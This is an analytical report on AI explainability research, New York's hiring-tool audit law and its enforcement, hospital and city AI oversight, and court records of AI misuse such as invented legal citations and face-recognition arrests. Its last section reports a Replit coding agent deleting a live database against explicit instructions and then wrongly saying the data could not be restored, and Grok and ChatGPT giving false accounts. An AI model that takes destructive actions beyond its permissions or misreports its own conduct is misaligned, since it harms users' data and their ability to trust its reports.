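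The guideline may have worked better than the policy because the tool applied it to every draft and suggested specific changes. But Obaidi and colleagues had no group that used an LLM without the guideline, so the LLM alone may explain the difference. They also measured how satisfied readers were with the wording, which doesn't show that readers understood more.

### How often researchers test explanations on people

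The researchers, not patients or nurses, judged the explanations in the retinopathy experiments. They had first interviewed patients, clinicians and regulators, but they admit that they may have been harsher than ordinary readers. An array of pixel values is clearly not a useful explanation for patients, but the 2% figure for clear explanations is still an expert opinion.

Researchers who invent explanation methods often don't consult the intended readers either. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, argued that most AI researchers, themselves included, were "building explanatory agents for ourselves, rather than for the intended users". The interviewed researchers' narrow view of explainability fits this argument, as does the developers' habit of writing for other developers.

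For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched the research database Scopus and found 18,254 papers whose titles or abstracts contained terms such as "XAI" or "explainable AI". Of these, 253 also had a phrase suggesting tests on people. Three people scored each of the 253, and the team excluded 16 as off topic. Of the remaining 237, 128 had tested a method on people, which is 0.7% of the original 18,254.

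That figure is almost certainly too low, because it is right only if none of the other 18,001 papers tested anything on people. A paper was counted among the 253 only if a word like "human" or "user" came just before one like "experiment", "evaluation" or "interview". An abstract that said "we ran a user study with 96 participants" would not have matched. The 18,254 also include papers that never proposed a method to test. Suh and colleagues reply that even if they were wrong by a factor of ten, the figure would be only 7%.

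Other counts suggest that they were wrong by more than that:

- Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found user studies in 11% of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. That is about 68 papers.
- *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), an earlier review, covered about 300 papers from AI conferences. According to Suh and colleagues, it found that one in five had evaluated their methods with users, while a third relied on anecdotal evidence alone.
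- *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) covers 82 papers with such evaluations in healthcare alone, which makes 128 across all fields hard to believe.

The 11% figure is not very precise. Moshkovitz and colleagues had an LLM read the papers, and they agreed with 88% of the 25 answers they checked by hand. A 12% error rate matters a lot for something that only about a tenth of the papers do. Still, 10 to 20% for AI conferences seems far more believable than 0.7%.

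Suh and colleagues' criticisms of the quality of the tests are harder to dismiss. Of the 128 papers, 13 didn't report how many people took part, and some tests used only two or three experts. Many studies used college students to evaluate tools meant for doctors or pilots. In many papers, researchers only asked people whether they thought the method was explainable, or whether they preferred it to an obviously worse alternative.

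The lack of a human test doesn't prove that researchers wrote a paper for themselves. Miller and colleagues say that not every paper needs one, because a computational problem can be worth solving first. Some researchers study a model's internals out of scientific interest and don't promise to help any user. Suh and colleagues also misreport the 2017 paper when they say that none of the works it surveyed involved empirical testing. Its results list human studies in 4 of the 14 on-topic papers that could have had one.

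The charge is fairer against papers that promise to help users. Suh and colleagues selected the 237 papers because their abstracts used terms that suggest tests on people, yet 46% had no such test. Some argued that their method was explainable by design, or implied that an explanation is obviously clear if it is short or in ordinary language. Researchers can't safely assume that an explanation will be clear even to other specialists, since the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' experiment misread charts made for people like them.

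Time and expense probably matter as much as ignorance. Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest that machine-learning researchers avoid user studies because they are slow and expensive, and they urge reviewers to give more credit for them. Their count left out research on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. Much of the knowledge about how to test explanations is therefore in a different field from the people who invent the methods.

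Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. When choosing a method, 53% had considered how easy it was to implement or how good its documentation was, and 47% had considered its popularity, but only 29% had considered the research behind it. And 44% had found it hard to explain the results to end users.

Testing a method on people doesn't guarantee that its output will suit everyone. Miller and colleagues praise the inventors of LIME for running experiments with people. About eight years later, 19% of the participants in the first retinopathy experiment used LIME, but hardly any of them produced something a patient could understand.

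## Records of who asks for information in hiring, hospitals and city government

Some people now have a legal right to information about the AI systems that affect them. Interviews can record what people say they would like to know, but official records such as complaint logs and auditors' files can show whether anyone asked, which office received the question and what the staff did with it. These records contain nothing about the people who never asked, or why they didn't.

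The most complete records come from New York City, which has a law on the use of AI in hiring. Two research teams have searched for the documents the law requires employers to publish, and state auditors have checked how the city enforces it.

### What New York's hiring law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that scores, ranks or classifies candidates for jobs or promotions. It was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial AI systems, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023. Employers can use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, and they must post a summary of the results on their websites. At least ten business days before using the tool, they must tell applicants who live in the city that it will be used and which qualifications and characteristics it will assess.

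Applicants can also ask in writing what data the tool collects, where the data come from and how long the employer keeps them. The employer has 30 days to answer, unless its website already gives this information. Applicants can't demand the reasons for a rejection. Employers have to explain in the notice how to request a different selection process, but the city's rules don't require them to offer one. *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a briefing from the law firm DLA Piper, describes this provision as a right to "opt out", which overstates it.

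The audit's main result is the impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. In an example from the city's rules, a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (52%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%). White applicants have the highest rate, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 44 divided by 52, or about 0.84. US federal agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking that law, although other anti-discrimination laws would still apply.

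The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two employers buy the same program for scoring résumés. One gives the score a weight of 40%, and experience and education 30% each, so the law applies. The other gives the score and experience 35% each and education 30%. Because the score counts no more than experience, this employer needs no audit and no notice, and someone who applies to both employers has no way to tell how the weights differ.

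### Employers that posted nothing

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) asked 155 Cornell University students to look for audits and notices from 391 employers, as a job seeker might. The students searched in October and November 2023 and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. Only 18 employers had posted an audit, and 13 had posted a notice. Of the 267 employers with openings in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

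These counts could be too low or too high. The students didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers send by email, which the law allows. They also missed two audits that employers supplied when the researchers wrote to them, and may have missed others. But the researchers had added employers already known to have posted audits to the list they sampled from, so the share of ordinary employers that posted audits could be even lower. Most of the list came from records of who hires Cornell graduates, so the study provides little evidence about jobs in warehouses or restaurants.

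An employer with nothing on its website may be breaking the law, but Wright and colleagues list seven possible explanations, several of them innocent. The employer may not use a tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have sent its notices privately, put its documents somewhere hard to find, or paid for an audit and kept the results to itself. Only one of the seven is that the employer doesn't know about the law. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

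Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. An employer could give this answer because it had no AI tools or because it had set the weight of its tool's score just low enough to fall outside the law. Another employer said it used such tools elsewhere but chose not to use them for New York jobs in order to comply. The law evidently changed that company's practice, even though it gave applicants no document to read.

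Some employers have a good reason not to post an audit even if they know what the law requires. A rejected applicant or a federal agency could use a published audit with a low ratio as evidence in a discrimination case. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and Wright and colleagues point out that a discrimination case can cost much more. In a companion study, auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post the results. One employer took down a report with two ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search, and the researchers got no reply when they asked why.

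The students' experience also suggests that publication does little for applicants. They clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit, often without success. Only 31% of the documents they thought might be audit reports were. Several employers had posted statements that they did not use such tools, and students mistook these for notices. One employer had posted a bias audit with a long disclaimer saying it believed the law didn't cover its tool. None of the audit reports explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. The law doesn't require employers to explain that a lower ratio means a worse result for that group.

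### What the published audits leave out

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, tried to collect every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. A team of six spent hundreds of hours on this and found 116 audits in 44 reports. Many reports cover several tools or jobs. About 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies, had posted one, although an industry report found that over 98% of them use software to track applicants. (Tracking software doesn't necessarily score anyone, so the other companies aren't all in breach.)

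In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, while Wright and colleagues found only nine such ratios among 386. These findings are more consistent than they seem, because the first counts audits and the second counts ratios, and an audit contains many ratios. The law requires separate figures for sex, for race and for combinations of the two, and the city's example has 23. If each ratio had a 9 in 386 chance of being low, independently of the others, about 40% of such audits would have at least one low ratio. Some low ratios will also be due to chance, since the smaller groups may contain only a handful of people.

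Missing data are a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants, and the calculations leave those people out. In the city's example, the tool also assessed 250 people whose race or sex was unknown. If 22 of them were Black applicants whom the tool rejected, and nothing else changed, the selection rate for Black applicants would fall from 170 in 390 to 170 in 412, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.84 to just under 0.8.

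Gerchick and colleagues did a similar calculation for the real audits that reported how many people were missing. If all of the missing people belonged to whichever group was being tested and the tool had rejected them all, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. If the missing people instead had the same mix of race and sex as the others, 28% could be below 0.8. Better-trained auditors couldn't solve this problem, because the city forbids them to estimate an applicant's race or sex from other data.

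Other faults do look like a lack of skill or care. Auditors can use invented test data if the employer has too few real applicants, and they did so in 16% of the reports. In one of these, a random-number function generated the applicants' scores. Such an audit doesn't measure what the tool does, so it would find hardly any bias in any tool. More than half of the audits contained an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible under the city's definition because every group is compared with the one that has the highest rate. The auditors had generally disagreed about which groups to include in the comparison. Applicants can't be expected to interpret the results when specialists read the formula in different ways.

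Anyone checking an employer's progress would also struggle, because the city keeps no public collection of audits and some employers replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023. The other employers may have stopped using their tools or skipped the second audit.

### How the city handled complaints

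The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published an audit that called the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 ineffective. Much of the detail comes from lawyers and consultants who summarised the audit for employers. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* is one of these summaries, written by Timko and Schmidt for DCI Consulting. DCI sells bias audits and produced about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected, so it stands to gain from stricter enforcement, but its summary agrees with the law firms' on the main findings.

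The Comptroller's staff called 311, the city's general hotline, and pretended to have complaints about hiring tools. According to DLA Piper, 75% of these calls never reached the department. A company's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports that 3 of the 12 calls were routed correctly and that the department received two real complaints in two years. One test caller was told to complain to the employer supposedly breaking the law. The hotline didn't record most of the test calls as complaints about hiring tools, so a researcher searching its records would have found little sign of them.

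The department had also checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems with the auditors' independence, their data and methods, and how the companies had posted the results. Nobody has confirmed that these were violations, and one company could have several. Even if half were false alarms, the department would have missed most of the rest.

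The department chose the 32 companies from lists, compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, of employers that had published audits. It therefore examined only employers that had made some effort to comply, and none that used a tool but posted nothing.

A few months before the audit came out, the department's commissioner gave the city council a different account. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) said the department had not received a significant number of complaints and would continue its "education-first approach". She described public hearings, round tables with businesses and civil rights groups, and messages to community organisations. The Comptroller considered this outreach minimal. Mayuga also said her department had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to enforce the law.

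### Why so few people complained

Two complaints in two years is very few for a city of more than eight million people, and misdirected calls can explain only a small part of the shortfall. If both complaints came by telephone, and real callers got through as often as the test callers, there would have been about eight attempts to complain. Twelve test calls are too few for a precise estimate, but even if only one call in 20 got through, there would have been only about 40 attempts. Most potential complainants must never have called.

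The department's website had no clear guidance on complaints about hiring tools. According to a list of frequently asked questions from the City of New York, a complaint should include the tool's name and type, details of the job, any notice the employer gave, and an explanation of the suspected violation. Applicants have the strongest grounds for complaint when an employer hides its tool, but that is also when they are least able to provide these details. Even the notice that the law requires doesn't have to include the tool's name.

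Applicants' lack of knowledge probably matters more than either of these problems. To complain about a missing notice, a person has to know that the employer used a tool, that the law required a notice, and that there wasn't one. A campaign could teach people about the law, but not which employers were secretly scoring their résumés. The violation itself causes this ignorance, so it would be odd to blame it on the public's poor AI literacy. Even an employer that complies can leave people uninformed, because a general notice on its website's careers page is enough.

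A low number of complaints doesn't prove that applicants were ignorant, however. There are several other reasons why people who knew about the law might not complain:

- They had little to gain. The law provides for fines, and a fine doesn't get a rejected applicant the job.
- Their complaint may have been about discrimination, which the department refers to the city's Commission on Human Rights.
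- There may have been little to complain about. The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread violations.

The department's argument is weak, since it had barely looked for violations and relied mainly on the lack of complaints, but it could still be right. The definition lets employers exclude themselves so easily that many tools may be legally exempt, and employers using those tools broke no rule by staying silent. The definition is probably the most important of the causes, because even clear instructions, a perfect hotline and well-informed applicants would produce few valid complaints if most employers could truthfully say that the law didn't apply to them.

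The Comptroller recommended that the department study why complaints were so rare. The department could do this by asking recent applicants whether they had encountered an AI tool, whether they had received a notice, and what they did about it. According to Timko and Schmidt, the department agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but it declined to do this study. It also declined to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints, citing its limited resources.

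Staff who knew too little about AI could have asked the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, which had agreed to advise them. The department had consulted this office when it wrote the rules, but didn't when it decided whether companies had broken the law. It didn't use its own enforcement workbook either. Lack of knowledge may explain why the staff missed so many of the 17 potential problems, but not why they used neither the experts nor the workbook. That looks more like bad procedure in a department that had been given a new duty without extra money.

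Enforcement may soon change. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), another law firm's briefing, reports that the department has a more aggressive commissioner, Sam Levine, more staff and a new research division. It advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees, though its title doesn't mention applicants.

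Connecticut has copied parts of New York's law but changed what applicants learn. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) explains that, from October 2027, employers there will have to disclose the tool's trade name, its purpose, and the kinds and sources of data it analyses. Applicants in Connecticut will therefore know the tool's name, which people filing complaints in New York are asked to give. The duty applies to any tool whose output is a "substantial factor" in a decision, which is broader than New York's test but still leaves employers some room for judgement. Connecticut doesn't require a bias audit, and its legislators dropped a proposal to make employers give the main reasons for an adverse decision.

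### Hospitals that relied on the seller

New York holds the employer responsible for the audit, not the company that built the tool. Yet Wright and colleagues note that the employer and its auditor usually cannot see the model or its training data. Hospitals that buy software that predicts patients' needs are in a similar position.

In August 2022 California's Attorney General began an inquiry into how hospitals deal with racial and ethnic disparities when they use commercial decision tools. The California Department of Justice (2026) described its findings in a letter opposing a federal plan to stop requiring model cards for hospital software. California hospitals now regularly use commercial decision tools for purposes ranging from treatment to managing revenue. Many told the inquiry that they relied on the vendor's own assessment that a tool was ethical and unbiased. They generally knew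 little about how the vendor had built the model, and said that important information was often proprietary.

Some hospitals had tried to prevent bias by removing patients' race from the data, but they didn't report checking whether this had worked, and often it doesn't. The letter cites a 2019 study in the journal *Science* of an algorithm that hospitals and insurers across the US used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm used the cost of a patient's care to estimate how much care the patient needed. Black patients tend to have less access to care, so their care costs less, and the algorithm underestimated how ill they were.

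An invented example shows why deleting race doesn't help. Two patients are equally ill, but one receives $12,000 of care a year and the other, who has trouble getting appointments, receives $7,000. A model that predicts cost will rank the first patient as needier, whether or not it knows either patient's race. The developers chose the wrong thing to predict, and a hospital that knows only which inputs the model uses could easily miss that.

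Trade secrecy explains part of what the hospitals didn't know. If a vendor won't describe its training data, hospitals can't judge whether the data resemble their own patients. But a hospital can test a tool's results without knowing how it works. It can use the scores and its own patients' records to check whether Black and white patients with the same score turned out to be equally ill. This takes a statistician and time, and a small hospital may have neither to spare. Still, a hospital that accepts the vendor's assurance without testing the tool can't blame secrecy alone.

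Patients are even less likely than hospital managers to ask. The letter mentions an algorithm at the University of California, San Francisco, that predicted which patients would miss their appointments, so that staff could book a second patient into the same slot. Poorer and marginalised patients were double-booked more often than others. A patient who had to wait because of double-booking would probably assume that the clinic was busy. The university reported the bias itself. If it hadn't looked, a log of patients' questions about the algorithm might well have stayed empty, but that would not have shown that the algorithm was fair.

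The California findings are weaker evidence than the New York audit. The letter calls them an initial analysis and doesn't state how many hospitals answered or how many it means by "many". The Attorney General's office wrote it to defend a disclosure rule, so it had a reason to emphasise what hospitals couldn't find out. The hospitals also had reasons to say they relied on vendors, since they were answering the state's chief law officer and relying on vendors shifts some of the responsibility. The inquiry mostly collected hospitals' accounts of themselves. Nobody made the equivalent of the Comptroller's test calls, for example by asking each hospital for its latest bias test and counting how many could produce one.

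### City agencies that list their own tools

Residents can't ask about a city's AI tools unless they know the tools exist. So New York's Local Law 35 requires an annual report on the algorithmic tools that city agencies use, and the agencies decide what to include in it.

The weakness of this arrangement came up at a council hearing in October 2024. Council member Jennifer Gutiérrez asked why the city's reports omitted Department of Education tools that an earlier audit by the Comptroller had identified. According to citymeetings.nyc's *Q&A on discrepancies between state comptroller's audit and agency reports* (2024), Alex Foard of the technology office replied that agencies are responsible for identifying and reporting their own tools. His office advises them on whether a tool meets the criteria, which include playing a part in the agency's decisions. An agency can therefore leave a tool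 off the list by deciding it doesn't meet the criteria, much as a private employer can decide that Local Law 144 doesn't apply.

An omission of this kind could be an honest mistake. Staff may not realise that a program they have used for years counts as an algorithmic tool, or that a software update has added AI to it. Or they may have read the criteria narrowly to save themselves work. Either way, the published list looks the same, and parents have no reason to ask about a tool that isn't on it.

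The Comptroller's first audit of AI in city government covered January 2019 to November 2022 at a sample of agencies, including the police and the child welfare service. It found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" to governing AI. A follow-up in August 2026 found that the city had only partly implemented the recommendations. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the city still had no complete inventory of its AI tools, no consistent standards and no formal process for the public to raise concerns. Some of its risk assessments were voluntary. Smart Cities Dive adds that the technology office had not finished its requirements for approving tools or its procedures for monitoring their accuracy and bias.

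The city replied that its March 2026 report listed a record number of tools. The number could have risen because agencies reported more thoroughly, which would be progress, or because they bought more AI. Without an independent inventory, nobody can tell how many tools are still missing from the report.

The lack of a formal process also limits what people can learn from complaint records about the city's own AI. A resident who suspects that an algorithm influenced a decision about their child can call 311 or write to the agency, but nobody has the job of collecting such complaints and looking for patterns. The city council has passed laws that create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to analyse agencies' tools, evaluate their risks and set up a process for public complaints. The office was due to be established by June 2026. By September the city had budgeted for six positions but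 announced nothing further about the office's work.

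## Court and incident records of misuse

New York's complaint files are almost empty, but court and incident records exist because someone noticed a problem. Court records often include sworn statements about what the AI's user believed. Three kinds of misuse recur: lawyers cite cases that a chatbot invented, police arrest someone because software found a similar face, and users believe a chatbot's account of its own behaviour.

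### A lawyer who took ChatGPT for a search engine

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury from a metal serving cart, and Avianca replied that he had sued too late. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that a bankruptcy had stopped the clock, but his firm's research service gave him only limited access to federal cases. The judge, Castel (2023), in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*, set out what happened next. Schwartz had heard about ChatGPT from the press and his family, and testified that he "falsely assumed" it was "like a super search engine". He asked it for cases that supported his argument, then for more of them, and it made them up. (Nearly half of Americans had a similar idea of chatbots in the Searchlight poll two years later.)

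Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed the argument on 1 March 2023, because Schwartz was not admitted to that court. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers wrote that they could not find most of the cases. In April the judge ordered LoDuca to produce the decisions. Schwartz understood that the court had looked for them without success, and he had searched for one, *Varghese*, without finding it. He still prepared a second filing with excerpts of the supposed decisions.

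At some point Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. It replied that the case "does indeed exist" and was in the two main legal databases. In May, Schwartz presented this answer as an assurance that had misled him. In June, he said that he had already suspected the case was fake and that the answer had confirmed his suspicion. Castel treated the change of story as evidence of bad faith.

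Ignorance of how ChatGPT works can explain the March filing, but hardly the April one. Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and wrote that the record would look quite different if they had admitted what they had done when the doubts first arose. Haste doesn't explain the March filing well, since the court had granted the extra month that Schwartz asked for. LoDuca's mistake didn't depend on any belief about AI, because he trusted a colleague of more than 25 years and checked the text only for style and grammar, without reading any of the cases.

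### More than two thousand cases

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, began collecting such cases in April 2025. His collection, *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material, and a few in which nobody confirmed that AI was involved. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives a total of 2,334 on 23 November 2026.

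The number of new cases seems to be falling. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth, which at that rate would reach about 200 for the full quarter. The fall may be smaller than it looks, because some decisions reach the database late. The database grew by 879 cases between 17 May and 23 November. If the second quarter's cases were spread evenly, only about 700 of these were decided in that period, and the other 175 or so must be older decisions added late. The counts for the latest quarters will probably grow in the same way.

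Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools for the decline. That is plausible, because lawyers don't seem to be avoiding AI. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. The mistakes may also be getting harder to see. According to *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026), a federal appeals court noted in February that the problem is now often false quotations or false statements of law. Checking only that the cited case exists will not catch these.

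These records don't give an error rate, because nobody counts the filings in which a lawyer used AI without trouble, or the invented cases that neither the opponent nor the judge looked up. Charlotin told Robert that there aren't that many cases, "all things considered". That is fair given how many documents courts receive, but the database can't show how many fakes went unnoticed.

For the same reason, it is hard to say who makes these mistakes most often. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, examined 114 US cases involving lawyers up to October 2025 and found that 90% of the firms were solo practices or had at most 25 lawyers. Small firms may have less help with checking and worse access to paid databases. But Pfefferkorn also describes the US legal profession as dominated by small and solo practices, so they could account for most of the cases without being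 more careless than large firms.

Most of the cases don't involve lawyers. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted the US entries in October 2026 and found 885 from people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers. Ignorance is a more plausible explanation when people represent themselves. In a British tax appeal, a woman named Harber submitted nine invented decisions and asked how the tribunal could be sure that the tax authority's cases were genuine. The tribunal pointed out that the judgments were on free public websites. She hadn't known about these websites, so even if she'd had a reason to check her own cases, she wouldn't have known how.

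### What two English lawyers knew

The tax appeal is one of the examples in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (Sharp, 2025), an English High Court ruling on two lawyers who had put invented cases before judges. The ruling examines both lawyers' explanations in unusual detail.

In one case, a trainee barrister cited five non-existent cases in a homeless man's claim against a London council. When the council's solicitor said he couldn't find them, she drafted a reply that dismissed them as "cosmetic errors". She denied using AI for research and said she knew it was unreliable. She later added that she might have read AI-generated summaries in search results without realising what they were, but the court received no evidence that the cases came from there. The judges thought she had either included fake citations deliberately or used AI and was lying about it. In either case, the problem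 was not that nobody had told her AI invents cases.

The other was a solicitor whose client was claiming £89.4 million from a Qatari bank. The client did his own legal research, partly with AI tools, and the solicitor used it without checking. The court's staff listed 45 citations, 18 of them to cases that did not exist. One invented decision bore the name of the judge dealing with the application. The High Court took this as a sign that the solicitor hadn't known the cases were fake, since a deliberate deception of that kind was bound to fail.

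Such indirect evidence matters because lawyers have a strong incentive to plead ignorance. In English law, putting false material before a court can be contempt, with up to two years in prison, but only if the person knew it was false or did not honestly believe it was true. Negligence isn't enough, so a lawyer who pleads ignorance is admitting to the lesser wrong, and a court usually can't tell what the lawyer was thinking. The plea is more convincing when other evidence supports it, such as Schwartz's saved prompts, which show him asking ChatGPT for cases as if it could find them.

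The High Court also listed the warnings that English lawyers had already received from the barristers' regulator in October 2023, the solicitors' regulator in November 2023 and the Bar Council in January 2024. The judges concluded that guidance alone was not enough. *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (Lee, 2026), compiled by a barrister, listed 76 confirmed or suspected UK cases by September 2026.

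### Judges who withdrew their own orders

In 2025 two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew decisions after the parties pointed out errors. In letters to a senator, both blamed AI use by their staff. Wingate's law clerk used the AI search tool Perplexity to summarise the case file, according to ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*. In Neals's chambers, a law school intern used ChatGPT for research. Neals said the intern acted "without authorization, without disclosure" and against the policies of both the chambers and the law school, according to FedScoop.

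Reuters' *Two federal judges say use of AI led to errors* (2025) reports that neither decision went through the chambers' usual review. The intern may not have known that ChatGPT invents material, but the rule against using it and the review should each have prevented the errors anyway. The consequences for Wingate's case lasted more than a year. Robinson's *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* (2026) reports that in October 2026 an appeals court threw out the injunction he had issued against a state law on diversity programmes and ordered that another judge take over.

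### Why the citations kept coming

Ignorance was a good explanation for citing invented cases in early 2023, when few lawyers had used a chatbot, but it is a poor explanation when people repeat the mistake after a judge has explained it to them. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who learned that he had cited an invented case, promised it wouldn't happen again, and cited more "at the end of the very next sentence". Five of the lawyers in Pfefferkorn's sample were involved in more than one case, and one of them was involved in four within 30 days.

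Some lawyers who have read about Mata may now wrongly think that only general chatbots invent cases, and that a legal publisher's product is safe because it retrieves real documents before it answers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which such products gave false information 17 to 33% of the time, though the versions tested are now out of date. Sellers had advertised some legal tools as free of hallucinations, so they were partly responsible for their customers' misconception.

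Haste and overwork contribute. Pfefferkorn points to heavy caseloads, illness and caring duties, and the law centre in the London housing case was an overstretched charity. But overwork excuses a lawyer least after an opponent has listed the missing cases, which is when Schwartz and the trainee barrister made things worse. By then, embarrassment and fear of punishment seem more likely explanations than lack of time.

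Weak checking best explains why these cases persist. Anyone can look up a citation in a few minutes, often for free, without understanding AI. In most of these cases, each person assumed that someone else had checked: LoDuca relied on Schwartz, the law centre on its barrister, and the solicitor on his client. Balayn and colleagues found the same habit in AI supply chains. Lawyers who don't understand AI can think checking is unnecessary, or that it takes too long when they are in a hurry, but a firm that always checked would catch the fake citations whatever its lawyers believed.

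Every recorded incident is, almost by definition, a failure of checking, because a lawyer who checks and finds an invented case deletes it before it reaches a judge or the database. This limits the argument, since the records don't show how many lawyers misunderstand chatbots but check anyway. They do show that warnings about AI failed to stop many lawyers who could easily have read them.

### Face recognition matches treated as identifications

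Police face recognition software compares a picture of a suspect with a database of photos and returns the most similar faces. If it wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million, a search of 10 million photos will turn up about ten innocent people, whether or not the culprit is in the database. Police departments that use such software therefore commonly tell officers to treat a match as a lead that needs other evidence. This warning is sometimes printed on the search result itself.

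Robert Williams's case against the city of Detroit shows how officers can appear to gather that evidence without actually obtaining it. In 2018 a man stole several watches from a shop in the city. Michigan's state police ran a still from the security video through face recognition software, which suggested Williams's old driving licence photo. Their report stated in capital letters that the result was "not a positive identification" and not probable cause for an arrest. A Detroit detective then put the photo in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor, who picked Williams. She had seen the video but not the theft itself. In January 2020 police arrested Williams in front of his wife and daughters and held him for about 30 hours.

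The detective may not have understood the subtle reason the line-up was nearly worthless. The software had searched for someone who looked like the man in the video, so a witness who had seen only the video was likely to pick the same person, even if that person was innocent. But the detective had the written warning and knew that the witness hadn't been in the shop.

Detroit settled in June 2024 for $300,000 and agreed that its police would no longer arrest anyone based solely on a face recognition match, or on a match followed directly by a photo line-up. The city also agreed to train its officers and to review cases back to 2017. The ban on match-plus-line-up arrests is the more important change, because it applies even if an officer has forgotten the training. National news coverage of Williams's arrest had not prevented another wrongful arrest. In February 2023, Detroit police arrested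 Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had nothing to do with, again after a match and a line-up.

Other departments have kept making the same mistake. In January 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that 15 departments in 12 states had arrested people after a match with no other evidence linking them to the crime. That April, New York police arrested Trevis Williams for indecent exposure after a match and a line-up, although he was about eight inches taller than the man the victim had described. In July 2025 police arrested Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, over bank fraud in North Dakota. She spent more than five months in jail before bank records showed that she had been in Tennessee at the time. Her case became widely known in March 2026.

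An officer doesn't need to understand algorithms to compare a suspect's height with the victim's description, or to ask where the suspect was that day. These officers had the facts, or could easily have got them, but stopped looking once the software had supplied a name. The records have the same weaknesses as the citation cases, though. They leave out searches that led to the right person or to nobody, and a defendant who never learns that police used face recognition can't challenge it. US law often protects officers from damages if their mistake was reasonable, so an officer facing a lawsuit has good reason to describe carelessness as an honest misunderstanding.

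### Asking a chatbot what it did

Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether the cases it had given him were real, relying on the source of the mistake to check it. In two incidents in the summer of 2025, people did the same with newer systems.

In July the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit. The agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, although Lemkin had told it to make no changes without permission. When he questioned it, it wrote that it had "panicked" and that the data could not be restored. Lemkin tried the restore function anyway, and it worked. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones. That change suggests a more useful explanation than panic, which is that the product had let an agent run destructive commands on real data while it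 was still developing an app.

In August the social network X briefly suspended the account of Grok, the chatbot made by its parent company, xAI. Once the account was back, users asked Grok why it had been suspended. It gave several incompatible answers, so they could not all be true. One was that it had accused Israel and the United States of genocide in Gaza, and some news outlets reported that explanation. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that the suspension was "just a dumb error" and that Grok didn't know the reason. Musk had an interest in playing the incident down and gave no details, so the exact cause remains unclear.

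The users wrongly assumed that a system has special knowledge of itself. A language model's account of its own conduct is also generated text, and can be wrong for the same reasons as its other stated reasoning. Grok would have needed access to X's moderation records to know about the suspension, and Replit's agent would have needed to test the restore function or read accurate documentation about it. Few users know which of these things a product can do, and they can't tell from a fluent first-person answer.

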